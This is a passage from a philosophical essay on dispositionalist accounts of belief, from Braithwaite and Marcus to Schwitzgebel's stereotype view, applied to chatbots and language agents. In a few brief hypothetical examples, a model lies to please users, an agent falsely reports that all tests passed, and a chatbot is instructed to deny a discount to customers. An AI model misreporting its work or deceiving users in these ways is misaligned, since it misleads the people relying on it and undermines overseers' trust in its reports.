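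Shanahan regards the bare model as completely passive, and he thinks it misleading to speak of the beliefs of such a thing. A dispositionalist needs a further argument to agree, since salt in a jar is passive and still soluble. One such argument is that salt dissolves in much the same way whoever drops it in water, but what a model's weights contribute to behavior depends on the system around them. The same weights could serve a chatbot, a novelist's writing aid or a robot. A dispositionalist therefore has reason to ask what the whole system believes before asking about the weights.

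Shanahan's demand for evidence from the world also goes beyond Braithwaite's theory, which concerns what a belief leads to, not how the believer acquired it or might revise it. BOT fails Braithwaite's test because it has only said "Burundi", which expresses something without acting on it. A conversational system can do more than this even if it produces only text. The lecturer notes that when we say a man "talked as if it were going to rain", we usually mean that he said something other than "it is going to rain", such as "you will need an umbrella". If a user asks BOT to plan a drive south from Rwanda, and BOT recommends checking the entry requirements for Burundi, it has used the proposition that Burundi is south of Rwanda as a premise without stating it.

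Whether a model can meet Braithwaite's other condition, entertaining P, depends on what entertaining is. Kriegel (2013), in *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, argues that it is best understood in terms of conscious experience. If so, showing that a model entertains P would require first showing that it is conscious. On a weaker reading, a system entertains P if it can process and use P. Models would easily meet this condition, but it would be a poor substitute for what Braithwaite had in mind.

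### How stable are a model's dispositions?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They argue that producing text can be a full-fledged action, since we would readily attribute beliefs and desires to a human being who could act only by writing. They also point out that some models already control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of potato chips among other objects and pick it up.

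Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence about text comes from experiments by Mei and colleagues in which models played economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. The earlier of two ChatGPT versions tended to offer more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. The later version's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for a smaller share as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can use game theory to deal with other players.

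They take instability to be potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its outputs as steps toward a single goal. They offer two possible responses. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. The other is to say that the varied outputs serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that a model that contradicts itself is sometimes lying.

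Both responses have problems. The first makes beliefs very short-lived. A dispositionalist can accept that, but the response doesn't help if small changes of wording alter the model's behavior within a conversation. The second can explain almost any output, because a model with the goal of pleasing could assert or deny P whatever it believed. Testing this explanation would require independent evidence of that goal.

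The game results don't settle the matter either. They show that a model's choices depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, but instability under rewording is also a case of choices depending on the preceding text. The results would support robust dispositions if a model adjusted to changes that mattered to its goal and ignored the rest. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore call for experiments that vary the prompts in these games and measure whether the strategies persist, and they conclude that the evidence about action is inconclusive. Their data come from models that are now several generations old, but greater skill in newer models would not by itself show that their choices are stable.

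### Agents that plan a party

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a more confident case for language agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short written life story. The program records each resident's observations as sentences in a file called the memory stream. A language model rates the importance of these memories, selects the relevant ones and draws general conclusions from them. It also writes a plan for the day, which it can revise when something unexpected happens.

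One resident's life story included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that she met every other resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do there, and then worked their suggestions into her plans. Without the goal of the party, it would be hard to see what these conversations had in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a dispositionalist should look for this kind of total pattern of behavior, which is like that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

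Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion is about what they call narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences. Wide dispositionalism, like Schwitzgebel's liberal version, includes them, so on that view a resident without consciousness would at best be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrow view, arguing that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

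The origin of a disposition doesn't matter on this kind of theory, so it is no objection that Park and colleagues wrote the goal into the resident's life story. Nobody wrote the conversations in advance, either. A better objection is that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best candidate for a resident's believing P is that a sentence stating P is in her memory stream, which fits representationalism more naturally. For a dispositionalist, the sentence helps to explain why the resident acts as she does, but it would not be a belief if the program never retrieved it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also accept that, on the narrow theories they discuss, a much simpler program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs if it responded to its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Some readers will see this as a reason to doubt the theories.

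The party case shows why we should attribute beliefs to the agent, not to the language model inside it. All the residents can use the same model, but they have different memories and act on them differently. One may act as if the party is on Tuesday while another has never heard of it.

Smallville's residents lived in a world made of text descriptions, but language agents now carry out long software tasks in which they open files, run programs, read error messages and change their plans when a program fails. This greatly weakens Shanahan's original argument, as one would expect from his own clarification. An agent can't check whether the pot is full, but it can check whether a folder is empty and then stop acting as if the file it wanted were there. In a long task, it must also keep relying on what it has found out. If it discovers early on that a library is out of date, it has to allow for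 this in many later steps that have little else in common, much as the woman's belief about the crowded bus could lead her to cycle or to walk.

Success at a long task is evidence that one instance of an agent has stable dispositions about the propositions relevant to that task. It is not evidence that another instance with differently worded instructions would act the same way, or that the agent has beliefs about unrelated subjects such as Vladivostok. But long tasks do let us compare an agent's actions with its words. If an agent reports that every test has passed and then repairs the code that failed, the repair is better evidence of what it believes than the report.

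## What did Marcus change by making states of affairs the object of belief?

Braithwaite held that a believer must have a proposition in mind, which seems to rule out dogs and babies. Ruth Barcan Marcus dropped this condition but kept his idea that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so. In *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1990), she called his theory "language-bound" and objected that it excluded unconscious beliefs and the beliefs of creatures without language.

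Marcus defined believing that S as being disposed to act as if S obtained, given one's desires, needs, other psychological states and external circumstances. S is a state of affairs, an arrangement of objects, properties and relations. London's being pretty, for example, consists of a city and a property. States of affairs can be actual or non-actual, so people can believe that London is pretty even if it is ugly. Marcus held that a state of affairs obtains or fails to obtain, but is not true or false.

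### What she was arguing against

Marcus's opponents took belief to be a relation to a sentence, or to something much like one. Davidson held that creatures without language have no beliefs, because a believer needs the concept of belief and only language users have it. The logician Gottlob Frege took the objects of belief to be abstract "thoughts". Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, suggests that Marcus thought these were really sentences, because Frege explained only in metaphors how anyone could come to believe a thought without putting it into words.

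Fodor's theory allows a dog to have beliefs if the dog has sentences in an inner language of thought. Marcus asked what would count as evidence that someone has an unconscious belief, and whether the evidence would have to be unconscious assent to an inner sentence. Fodor can easily answer that the evidence is whatever behavior the inner sentence would explain. The question is harder for philosophers who identify believing with assenting.

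Marcus's view also has a difficulty, because we call beliefs true or false, but dispositions are neither. Richard proposes a solution on her behalf. Tree rings are not true or false, but what they indicate about the tree's age is. Similarly, a dog's dispositions to avoid thin ice relate it to a state of affairs, and we can call its belief true if a sentence describing that state of affairs would be true, even though the dog has no such sentence.

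### Jean and Fido

In Marcus's main example, a man called Jean and his dog Fido are lost in a desert, and both behave as thirsty creatures do. They see what looks like water and hurry toward it, but it is a mirage. We would explain Jean's behavior by saying that he wants a drink and believes there is something to drink over there. Marcus asks on what ground we can deny Fido the same desire and belief. Jean could tell us what he believes, but he can act on the belief without saying anything. Both act as if a certain state of affairs obtained when it does not.

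Marcus granted that language helps us work out exactly what someone believes. Jean can correct us if we describe his belief wrongly, but Fido can't, so it is safer to say that Fido believes there is something drinkable ahead than that he believes there is water. Whether he can recognize water depends partly on whether dogs can tell it from other liquids about as well as we can, which she thought was an empirical question. The same caution applies to infants, who reach for things long before they can name them.

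### Words and deeds

If belief doesn't require language, assenting to a sentence is only one of many things a believer may do. In "Rationality and Believing the Impossible" (1983), Marcus wrote that the sentences we assent to, however sincerely, are "often poor indicators of what we believe". She was thinking of self-deception. A man may sincerely say that he loves someone and yet treat her cruelly. Marcus would call him irrational even if he has made no logical mistake, because she took rationality to depend on how well all the signs of belief fit together. She also pointed out that people sometimes discover what they believe and only then report it, which they could not do if having a belief required putting it into words.

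Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, goes further and argues that physical actions override words, because they commit the agent to more. A man who says a bridge over a ravine is safe risks nothing himself if he is wrong, but he risks a great deal if he crosses it. This is a good reason to give physical actions more weight in many cases, but Marcus's definition doesn't imply that they override words, because it covers speaking as well as other ways of acting. A man terrified of heights may refuse to cross a bridge he believes is safe, and then his words are the better guide to what he believes.

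Wilkinson applies Marcus's view to the Capgras delusion, in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One patient, DS, calmly described his father's supposed double as a nice guy and showed strikingly little concern about where his real father was. Another, whom Wilkinson calls Fred, once urged his wife to go with him to report her own disappearance. But he was usually pleased to see the "double" and treated her as gently as when they were dating.

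Wilkinson concludes that some of these patients do not believe what they sincerely say. Others may well believe it, since the delusion reportedly leads to violence against the supposed impostor in 18 percent of cases. A patient who frantically called the police would also be acting as if a relative were missing. Even if he had poor evidence and ignored every argument against him, on Marcus's view he would still have a belief, though a bad one.

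### Can anyone believe the impossible?

Marcus also claimed, more surprisingly, that nobody can believe something impossible. She first argued for this in 1981 in response to a puzzle about assent that Kripke had raised in *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979). The puzzle relies on the seemingly obvious principle that a competent speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it says. Kripke's Pierre, a Frenchman, hears that London is beautiful and assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from the people around him and assents to "London is not pretty". Since he doesn't realize that the two names refer to one city, he would also assent to the claim that Londres is pretty and London is not.

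Marcus had helped to revive the theory that the meaning of a name is the thing it names. On that theory, Pierre has assented to a contradiction, though he may be an excellent logician. Marcus kept the theory but changed the principle about assent, holding that assent shows belief only if the state of affairs is possible. On her view, Pierre does not believe the contradiction.

She supported this by considering what people should say when they discover their mistake. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both Venus. Suppose someone has always denied that they are the same and then learns that they are. Marcus thought that if she were in this position, she would say she had been wrong to claim she ever believed they were different, rather than that she had given up a belief. People already talk this way about knowledge, since someone who learns that P is false withdraws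 the claim to have known it. Marcus thought that someone who learns that P is impossible should likewise withdraw the claim to have believed it.

Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, expects that many readers will not share Marcus's intuition. To him, it seems more natural to say that we used to believe, falsely, that Hesperus was not Phosphorus. He finds the comparison with knowledge appealing but points out that elegance is not a sign of truth. Richard adds a logical difficulty. A person who withdraws her claim will usually say that she *thought* she believed that Hesperus was not Phosphorus. But if nobody can believe an impossibility, she could not have had that belief, so she could not have believed that she had it either.

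Olsson also doubts that the proposal solves Kripke's puzzle. Pierre still believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not, because each state of affairs is possible by itself. Marcus accepted this result. But if it is puzzling that a rational, careful person could believe a contradiction, it is almost as puzzling that he could have two beliefs that contradict each other.

Marcus's best argument relies on the connection between belief and action. Beliefs are supposed to guide us toward what we want, and it is hard to see what acting as if London both were and were not pretty would involve. Someone who really believed this contradiction should behave oddly, but Pierre behaves normally.

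Mathematical errors are a problem for this argument. Suppose a builder thinks that 3 times 17 is 61, and orders 61 tiles for a floor three tiles wide and 17 long. His behavior is coherent, and anyone who knows about his mistake can predict it. Marcus could reply that the builder believes only that this floor needs 61 tiles, which is false but possible, since the floor could have been larger. But he would also put out 61 chairs for three rows of 17 and correct a pupil who wrote 51. The obvious description of what these actions have in common is that he believes 3 times 17 is 61, and a dispositionalist has more reason than most philosophers to accept it.

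Richard shows that even a creature without language might believe something impossible. He adapts Aesop's fable of the dog that carries a piece of meat across a stream, sees its reflection, and takes it for another dog with another piece. In Richard's version, the dog drops its meat on the plank it is crossing so that it can fetch the piece below and then carry both. It plans to leave a piece of meat in one place, pick up the same piece somewhere else, and put the two together. The plan is impossible, but the dog's behavior makes sense because it knows the meat in two ways, by the feel of it in its mouth and by sight.

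Richard argues that a believer's behavior depends on both the state of affairs and such connections to an object, which he calls epistemic liaisons. This explains why someone can deny that Hesperus is Phosphorus and behave sensibly, whereas we would expect very strange behavior from someone who denied that Hesperus is Hesperus. On Marcus's theory of names, both people deny the same thing. If Richard is right, Marcus's definition must be amended so that the circumstances that determine how a believer would act include the believer's connections to the things the belief is about.

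In her last discussion of the subject, Marcus conceded part of this. She allowed that a person who uses two names for one object, and says that it has a property under one name and lacks it under the other, is disposed to act as if something impossible obtained. But she recommended revising the concept of belief to exclude such cases, so that assent would show belief only if the person's actions, including what he says, were coherent. Brown (1991), in *Believing the impossible*, objects that Marcus's defense, if it worked, would justify rejecting many ordinary attributions of belief. That is a lot to give up for what may be only a partial solution to Kripke's puzzle. Taking states of affairs as the objects of belief doesn't require this revision, because, as Olsson notes, there are impossible states of affairs just as there are impossible propositions. A dispositionalist can therefore accept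 what Marcus says about Fido and about assent while allowing that people believe impossible things.

### Assent without action

On Marcus's view, Fido is a better candidate for having beliefs than a chatbot that only produces text. Fido acts, though he cannot assent to anything, while the chatbot will assent to sentences on almost any subject but may do little else. If assent were what mattered, the chatbot would be the better candidate.

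Marcus briefly discussed a computer that has proper deductive rules and one contradiction. In standard logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the computer will admit any sentence to what she calls its "register of affirmations". She thought this raised no problem of coherence, in her sense, as long as the sentences did not guide any further action. In the same paper she quotes a conversation in which Alan Turing told Ludwig Wittgenstein that a contradiction does no real harm until it is applied, for example in building a bridge that may then fall down. Language models do not derive their sentences by strict deductive rules, and they do not affirm everything just because their training text contains contradictions, but her point does not depend on how the machine arrives at its sentences.

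If a chatbot relies on Burundi's being south of Rwanda when it plans a user's drive, that is some evidence that it believes this. But the state of affairs consists of two countries and a relation, and a skeptic may say that a text-only model deals only with their names. Wilkinson notes that a person can believe that the sentence "This poem has a synecdoche in it" is true without knowing what a synecdoche is. Similarly, the model might believe only that "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a good answer to a certain question. Marcus's theory allows such beliefs, in which a sentence is part of the state of affairs, but they are beliefs about words. One reply is that many people also know Burundi only through words, although they, unlike the model, could get there by driving south from Rwanda.

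Giving a model tools supplies some of what is missing. Suppose an agent says that a folder holds the only copy of a report, and then backs up the folder before reorganizing the disk. Its commands are still text, but they act on the folder itself. The agent may have nothing to lose, unlike the man on the bridge, so Wilkinson's point about personal risk doesn't carry over. But he also observes that nobody, and this includes the agent, can perform an action whose success depends on the same state of affairs both obtaining and not obtaining. The agent can write that a file exists and deny it in the next sentence, but a command to open the file will succeed only if the file is there.

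Marcus's definition also mentions desires and needs, and giving a language model tools does not obviously give it either. We take Fido's running as a sign that he expects a drink partly because he is thirsty, and it is much less clear what plays the role of thirst in a language model.

Making states of affairs the object of belief also suggests a test that needs no tools, which is to compare what a model says in different languages. London's being pretty is the same state of affairs whether it is described in English or in French, so on Marcus's view believing it involves the same dispositions. A model that praised London's beauty to English speakers and told French speakers that Londres was ugly would resemble Pierre. But Pierre contradicts himself because he doesn't know that the two names refer to one city, and that can't explain the contradiction in a model that reliably translates "Londres"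 as "London". By Marcus's revised principle, the model's assent in either language would not show that it believed what it said.

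## How does Schwitzgebel's stereotype account work?

Marcus, like Braithwaite, defined believing by how a person is disposed to act, but some people cannot or will not act on what they believe. A recently paralyzed woman may believe that it is raining but be unable to fetch an umbrella or remark on the weather. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong could have said so, but took care not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this loose connection between belief and behavior as one of two standard objections to traditional dispositionalism. A dispositionalist can say that the woman would fetch an umbrella if she recovered, and that the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed. But to be right about these people, the definition would have to include every such condition, which would make it unwieldy.

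Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1963. He imagined a society of "super-spartans", who feel pain but show almost none of the usual pain behavior. People could hide their opinions just as thoroughly. Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", from 1994, have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them.

### Looking inward

Liberal dispositionalists reply that beliefs also involve dispositions to have private thoughts and feelings. The Muscovite condemns the purges in silent speech and feels disapproval when he hears of another arrest. The paralyzed woman would be surprised to learn that the streets were dry. Schwitzgebel gives a similar reply about the super-spartans and the weather watchers, and adds that without even these inner dispositions, there would be no reason to regard them as believers. They also have ordinary excuses for not showing their beliefs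 in outward behavior, since the super-spartans don't want to reveal anything and the weather watchers can't.

Counting inner dispositions also helps with the opposite problem, where something behaves like a believer but isn't one. In *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel points out that a puppet has no experiences and does no reasoning, however lifelike its movements. A man who pretends to believe P while believing it is false does reason, but he relies on P being false when he plans the deception. Schwitzgebel compares him to an extravert who accepts a large sum to act like an introvert but is still an extravert.

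But inner dispositions can also be blocked. A frightened Muscovite might train himself never to think about the purges. A dispositionalist would then have to add a condition about what he would think if he were less afraid, and conditions of this kind made the traditional theory unwieldy. The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly says that the wider range of dispositions helps only "to some extent". Moore and Botterill's *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) argues that Schwitzgebel's changes do not rescue dispositionalism and that a theory of stored representations explains the evidence better.

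### What a stereotype is

Schwitzgebel calls the relevant cluster of dispositions a stereotype, by which he means a cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with something. The stereotype of a tiger includes having stripes and four legs. A white or three-legged animal can still be a tiger, but not a stereotypical one. A stereotype made up entirely of dispositions is a dispositional stereotype. The stereotype for being hot-tempered, for example, includes tendencies to respond angrily to minor provocations, cool down slowly after a fight, and become frustrated quickly when thwarted.

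Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief has behavioral dispositions to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, and to say that there is beer in the fridge when the subject comes up. She has phenomenal dispositions to say the same thing silently to herself and to feel surprised if she opens the fridge and finds no beer. She is also disposed to draw conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house, and to acquire desires or habits that fit the belief. Schwitzgebel calls these dispositions cognitive because they manifest as mental states that we cannot fully describe in terms of experience. Some dispositions mix these types, such as the disposition to search the fridge anxiously when the beer has unexpectedly run out, which involves both behavior and feeling.

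Nobody could finish this list, and people don't learn it item by item. Schwitzgebel therefore defines the stereotype by what people *are apt to* associate with a belief, whether or not they have ever thought about that belief. For example, probably no one had considered the belief that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard before Schwitzgebel made it up, but readers can easily work out how someone who held it would behave if Ed offered to lend them the ball.

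Schwitzgebel explains believing P as having the dispositions that people associate with believing P. He denies that this is circular, because he is relying on the psychology that everyone already uses. We can find out what people expect of someone who thinks there is beer in the fridge without first settling what a belief is, just as we can find out what they expect of a hot-tempered person.

People's expectations differ, though. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) takes the associations of well-educated English speakers as his default and turns to smaller groups for specialized terms. Two observers with different stereotypes might then give different answers about whether someone believes P, and both be right. Schwitzgebel accepts this, and thinks such differences will usually be small among people who share a culture. The disagreement is also limited, because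 the observers can still agree on everything the person would do, think and feel, and differ only on whether "believes P" is a good summary.

A stereotype can also be inaccurate. Suppose everyone expected people who believe the ice is thin to turn pale, although hardly any of them do. Turning pale would then be part of the stereotype, and nearly everyone with the belief would deviate from it. Ideally, people would revise the stereotype, and Schwitzgebel thinks science can legitimately lead them to do so.

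### What it takes to match

On this account, to believe P is to match the stereotype for believing P "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". It is always correct to describe someone with every disposition in the stereotype as believing P, and never correct if they have none. In between, the description becomes more apt as the person has more of the dispositions, and central ones count for more than marginal ones. Being ready to look in the fridge for beer is central to the beer belief, while concluding that something in the house is made from barley is presumably marginal. Schwitzgebel gives no figure for how close the match must be.

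Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for any belief. None is necessary because, for example, Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge and never offer it to anyone. Even the best candidate for a sufficient disposition, the tendency to feel assent when one says P to oneself, is not enough. A student may feel approval as she repeats a sentence from Kant that she barely understands. Schwitzgebel calls such a state the "wraith" of an attitude, because it has the feeling that goes with a judgment and very little else. He would give the same answer to a philosopher who identifies belief with the feeling of conviction.

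The phrase "in appropriate respects" allows the standard for ascribing a belief to vary with our purposes. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, and remembers it. But she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans, so she will not conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. We can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on historical dates, but we may hesitate if we want to know what she understands about the settlement of America. Schwitzgebel stresses that her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best brief description of it changes.

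### Stingy Joe and the bomb

All these dispositions hold only other things being equal, so a theorist has to decide which failures count against a belief. Failures caused by excusing conditions don't count. For example, Joe may be so stingy with his beer that he won't offer any to a thirsty guest, or even admit that he has some, but it is still just as accurate to say that he believes the beer is there. The same is true if he says nothing because speaking would set off a hair-trigger bomb, or because he has momentarily blacked out.

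Suppose instead that a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none. He understood the question, he isn't lying, and nothing is forcing him to say it. We would naturally conclude that he doesn't realize there is beer in the fridge. The case is less clear if Joe knows that the fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. His ignorance partly excuses his answer, and it is hard to say whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

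When someone with a belief doesn't show the expected outward behavior, it is easy to find an excuse. Schwitzgebel remarks that it is usually enough to imagine a well-armed sociopath who forbids the behavior. A lack of surprise is much harder to excuse. If Joe opened the fridge, noticed that the beer was gone and felt no surprise at all, we would doubt that he had fully believed it was there.

One possible rule for telling excused failures from real ones is that excused failures occur only in a narrow range of circumstances. Stingy Joe deviates from the stereotype only while a guest might drink his beer, and he will go to the fridge once the guest leaves. But a sincere denial suggests that he will deviate in many other situations too.

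Schwitzgebel concludes that this rule adds nothing, because saying that a generalization holds other things being equal already means overlooking exceptions that don't threaten its general accuracy. For example, traffic on Los Angeles freeways slows down around five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday or a freak snowstorm has closed the roads, and nobody could list every exception in advance. In his view, deciding whether to excuse a failure means judging how widely the generalization is likely to break down and how much a breakdown in those circumstances matters for the purpose at hand. Practice guides these judgments better than explicit rules do. Joe's inability to form words excuses his silence if we are interested in what he believes, but not if we are assessing how well his tongue works.

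### Do excuses make the account untestable?

One worry is that, without a rule for which excuses count, a dispositionalist can defend any claim about what someone believes by inventing an excuse. Suppose the claim is that Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. If he doesn't offer his guest a beer, the dispositionalist can say he is stingy. If he doesn't drink one himself, he isn't thirsty, and if he buys more, he is stocking up.

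But even without a general rule, we can test a particular excuse, because each one has consequences we can check. If Joe kept quiet out of stinginess, he should be willing to drink the beer alone, and he should be annoyed if the guest wanders toward the fridge. If he searches the rest of the house for beer after the guest has gone, the excuse was wrong. Because there is no general rule, however, two people who know everything about Joe's dispositions may disagree about the Budweiser case, and no further fact about him will settle it.

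Permanent excuses are more troublesome. The weather watchers will never be able to act, so any evidence of their beliefs would have to come from their inner lives, which nobody else can observe. Strawson stipulates that they have the beliefs, but someone who met a real weather watcher could not tell it from a rock by its behavior. This is a problem about how we find out what others believe, and a liberal dispositionalist can consistently say that there are beliefs nobody else will ever detect.

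An instruction could excuse a language model much as stinginess excuses Joe. Suppose a company tells its chatbot not to mention a discount, and the chatbot tells a customer that there isn't one. As with the model told to assume that a bridge is closed, a better test is what it says once the instruction is removed. We could also ask the same instance to calculate what the company will earn from each sale. If its answers still left out the discount, the instruction would no longer explain the denial. We could also ask Joe what he was thinking when he refused. A model can answer that question too, but it is far less clear that its answer would report an experience.

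### Beliefs and personality traits

Schwitzgebel proposes that believing P is the same sort of thing as being an extravert. He thinks people already accept this kind of account for personality. Being an extravert means enjoying parties and meeting new people, being talkative, taking the lead in social situations, and so on. No extravert does all of this all the time. An extravert's brain makes her this way, but anything with exactly the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was inside it.

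Some cases seem to fall between belief and character trait. A man who believes he is God's gift to women may never say so, even to himself, and he may be an atheist. But he takes it for granted that women find him attractive, expects his advances to succeed, and explains away or quickly forgets the ones that don't. We would expect such cases if beliefs and traits have the same structure. Schwitzgebel also thinks it misleading to suppose that the man's mind contains a stored sentence about God's gifts.

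Beliefs, however, can change much faster than traits. Extraversion usually lasts for years, but a glance into an empty fridge can end the belief that there is beer in it, along with the dispositions to offer beer, plan on having one, and be surprised to find none. The comparison still holds, because dispositions can be short-lived. But this example raises the question of why so many dispositions change together, and a representationalist can readily answer that a single stored record has changed.

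Schwitzgebel also extends the account to attitudes in general, including wanting, hoping, resenting, loving and valuing. He says that to have an attitude is, at root, "to live a certain way". To value one's marriage, for example, is to work through tensions ungrudgingly, to be willing to compromise one's career, and to be alarmed when one's spouse seems to lose interest. Saying that one values it is only a small part of this. The phrase "living a certain way" sounds grandiose for a trivial attitude, such as wanting a plum rather than a peach, because most of the pattern concerns what the person would do in situations that never arise. Some attitudes also require more than dispositions, as knowing that P requires P to be true.

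On Schwitzgebel's account, different attitudes can overlap. He once had a neighbor, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he could not afford a four-year college. Suppose Ethan generally lived as if the truck mattered more. Almost the same dispositions would then make it true that he wanted the truck more than college, valued it more, and believed it was more important. Some will regard this overlap as an objection, because philosophers usually treat beliefs and desires as very different kinds of state. But Ethan's belief would be about what is important. It would be much harder to find a desire that overlapped so closely with the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

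### What counts as the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends a more general view that he shares with behaviorists and interpretationists. A superficialist about a property holds that readily observed facts, not deeper ones, make something have that property. What counts as the surface depends on the subject. One superficialist about cats might accept a robot as a cat if it looks and acts enough like one. Another might count internal organs as part of the surface, and so require a heart and kidneys but not feline DNA or ancestry.

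For belief, Schwitzgebel's surface includes actual and potential behavior and conscious experience, as well as cognitive states that we can ultimately understand in those terms. It excludes brain states and low-level cognitive architecture. This is an odd use of "surface", because a silent feeling of doubt is hidden from everyone but the person who has it. The earlier paper explains the surface better, as the features that people ordinarily recognize as characteristic of an attitude. Everyone knows that a person who believes P will be surprised to find that P is false, even if nobody else can see the surprise, but hardly anyone has expectations about that person's neurons.

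Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. She might also put on plaid dungarees to drive away an unwanted suitor. The belief should lead her to do this in these circumstances, even though wearing them would count against her having the belief if we judged by a simple list of behavior.

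### Intuitions about unusual believers

Schwitzgebel first defends superficialism by arguing that it fits our intuitions about cases. He expects most people to ascribe the belief about dungarees to any creature that acts, thinks and feels accordingly, however different its internal architecture is from ours, as with Breana, his alien without the usual representations.

Schwitzgebel is less confident about cases in which behavior and experience don't match. If a creature behaves like a believer but has no experiences at all, people's intuitions probably differ. If it behaves as though it hated dungarees but feels delight when it sees them, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet, people will be much more reluctant to say that it has the belief. They will still ascribe the belief to someone who has the experiences but can't act because of paralysis. When a person feels passionately confident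 of P but has no inclination to assert it or act on it, and no excuse such as paralysis, Schwitzgebel thinks people either have different intuitions or have no clear intuition.

Schwitzgebel uses the same method against other theories, such as the view that a belief must be open to revision in the light of evidence. He asks us to imagine someone who asserts P, reasons from it and plans on it, but stubbornly ignores all evidence against it. He thinks we would say that this person believes P very strongly. A reader replied that we often have other names for such states, such as "prejudice" and "faith". We do, but the objection is weak because we also say that a prejudiced man believes what he says about his neighbors.

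These are mostly Schwitzgebel's own predictions about what people would say. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko disagrees with him and thinks the ordinary concept of belief is deep, meaning that it requires stored internal states that cause behavior. Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept has conflicting elements, and that philosophers can make it precise in more than one way. If he is right, intuitions alone cannot establish superficialism, and the choice between superficial and deep accounts depends largely on which concept would be most useful.

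### Schmelief

Schwitzgebel's pragmatic defense starts from why we care what people believe. You might want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because you are choosing her birthday present, or because your new boyfriend wears them and you wonder what she is quietly thinking. In either case you care about what she would do, feel and infer, and you would care about her cognitive architecture only because it supports them.

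Schwitzgebel then supposes that we reserve "belief" for people with the usual architecture and invent the word "schmelief" for people who have the same dispositions but a different architecture. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululief". It would be the most useful of the three words in everyday life, and the only one we could safely apply to a new acquaintance. He concludes that lululief is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

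The example makes a good case that we need a word for the shared pattern, but the narrower words could still be useful. A psychologist trying to change Trina's and Jordan's minds might find that a technique that worked on one failed on the other, which would give her good reason to distinguish belief from schmelief. Similarly, jewelers find the word "jade" useful although it covers two different minerals, while geologists have a separate word for each. The pragmatic defense is therefore strongest as an argument about everyday speech, where people rarely know or need to know anything about each other's architecture.

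Schwitzgebel gives a pragmatic argument for including inner life as well. We want to know what our friends think and feel, not just to predict what they will do. So on his view, something with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. But he has no strong objection to a superficialism based on behavior alone, and he proposes the term "belief*" for the states of robots and language models that behave like believers.

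Usefulness also counts against theories that identify our beliefs with what we sincerely endorse. On such a theory, a man who treats women as stupid could take comfort in his sincere belief in equality. Schwitzgebel thinks we should reserve important words like "believe" for the broad patterns in how people live, partly because this encourages them to examine themselves more honestly. This is a moral reason for preferring a definition, and a philosopher who thinks there is a fact about what belief is, independent of what we would like it to be, will not accept it as evidence. Schwitzgebel doesn't think there is such a fact. He compares asking what belief really is to asking whether the ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game.

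### Is superficialism unscientific?

Some philosophers object that a scientific theory of belief should describe the mechanisms that produce behavior. Schwitzgebel is happy for scientists to study these mechanisms, but he points out that they would be studying how humans, or perhaps mammals, come to have beliefs. An account of belief in general should not rule out aliens or AI systems merely because they work differently. Personality psychologists study extraversion as a pattern of dispositions, and few would call them unscientific for not defining it in terms of neurons.

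He also thinks that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture" by treating a cartoon sketch of the mind as if it were real. In 2012 he wrote that no brain-imaging study had produced categories that served our purposes in ascribing attitudes better than everyday ones. He made a possible exception for remembering and seeing, where he thought psychology might be mature enough to begin to challenge the everyday categories.

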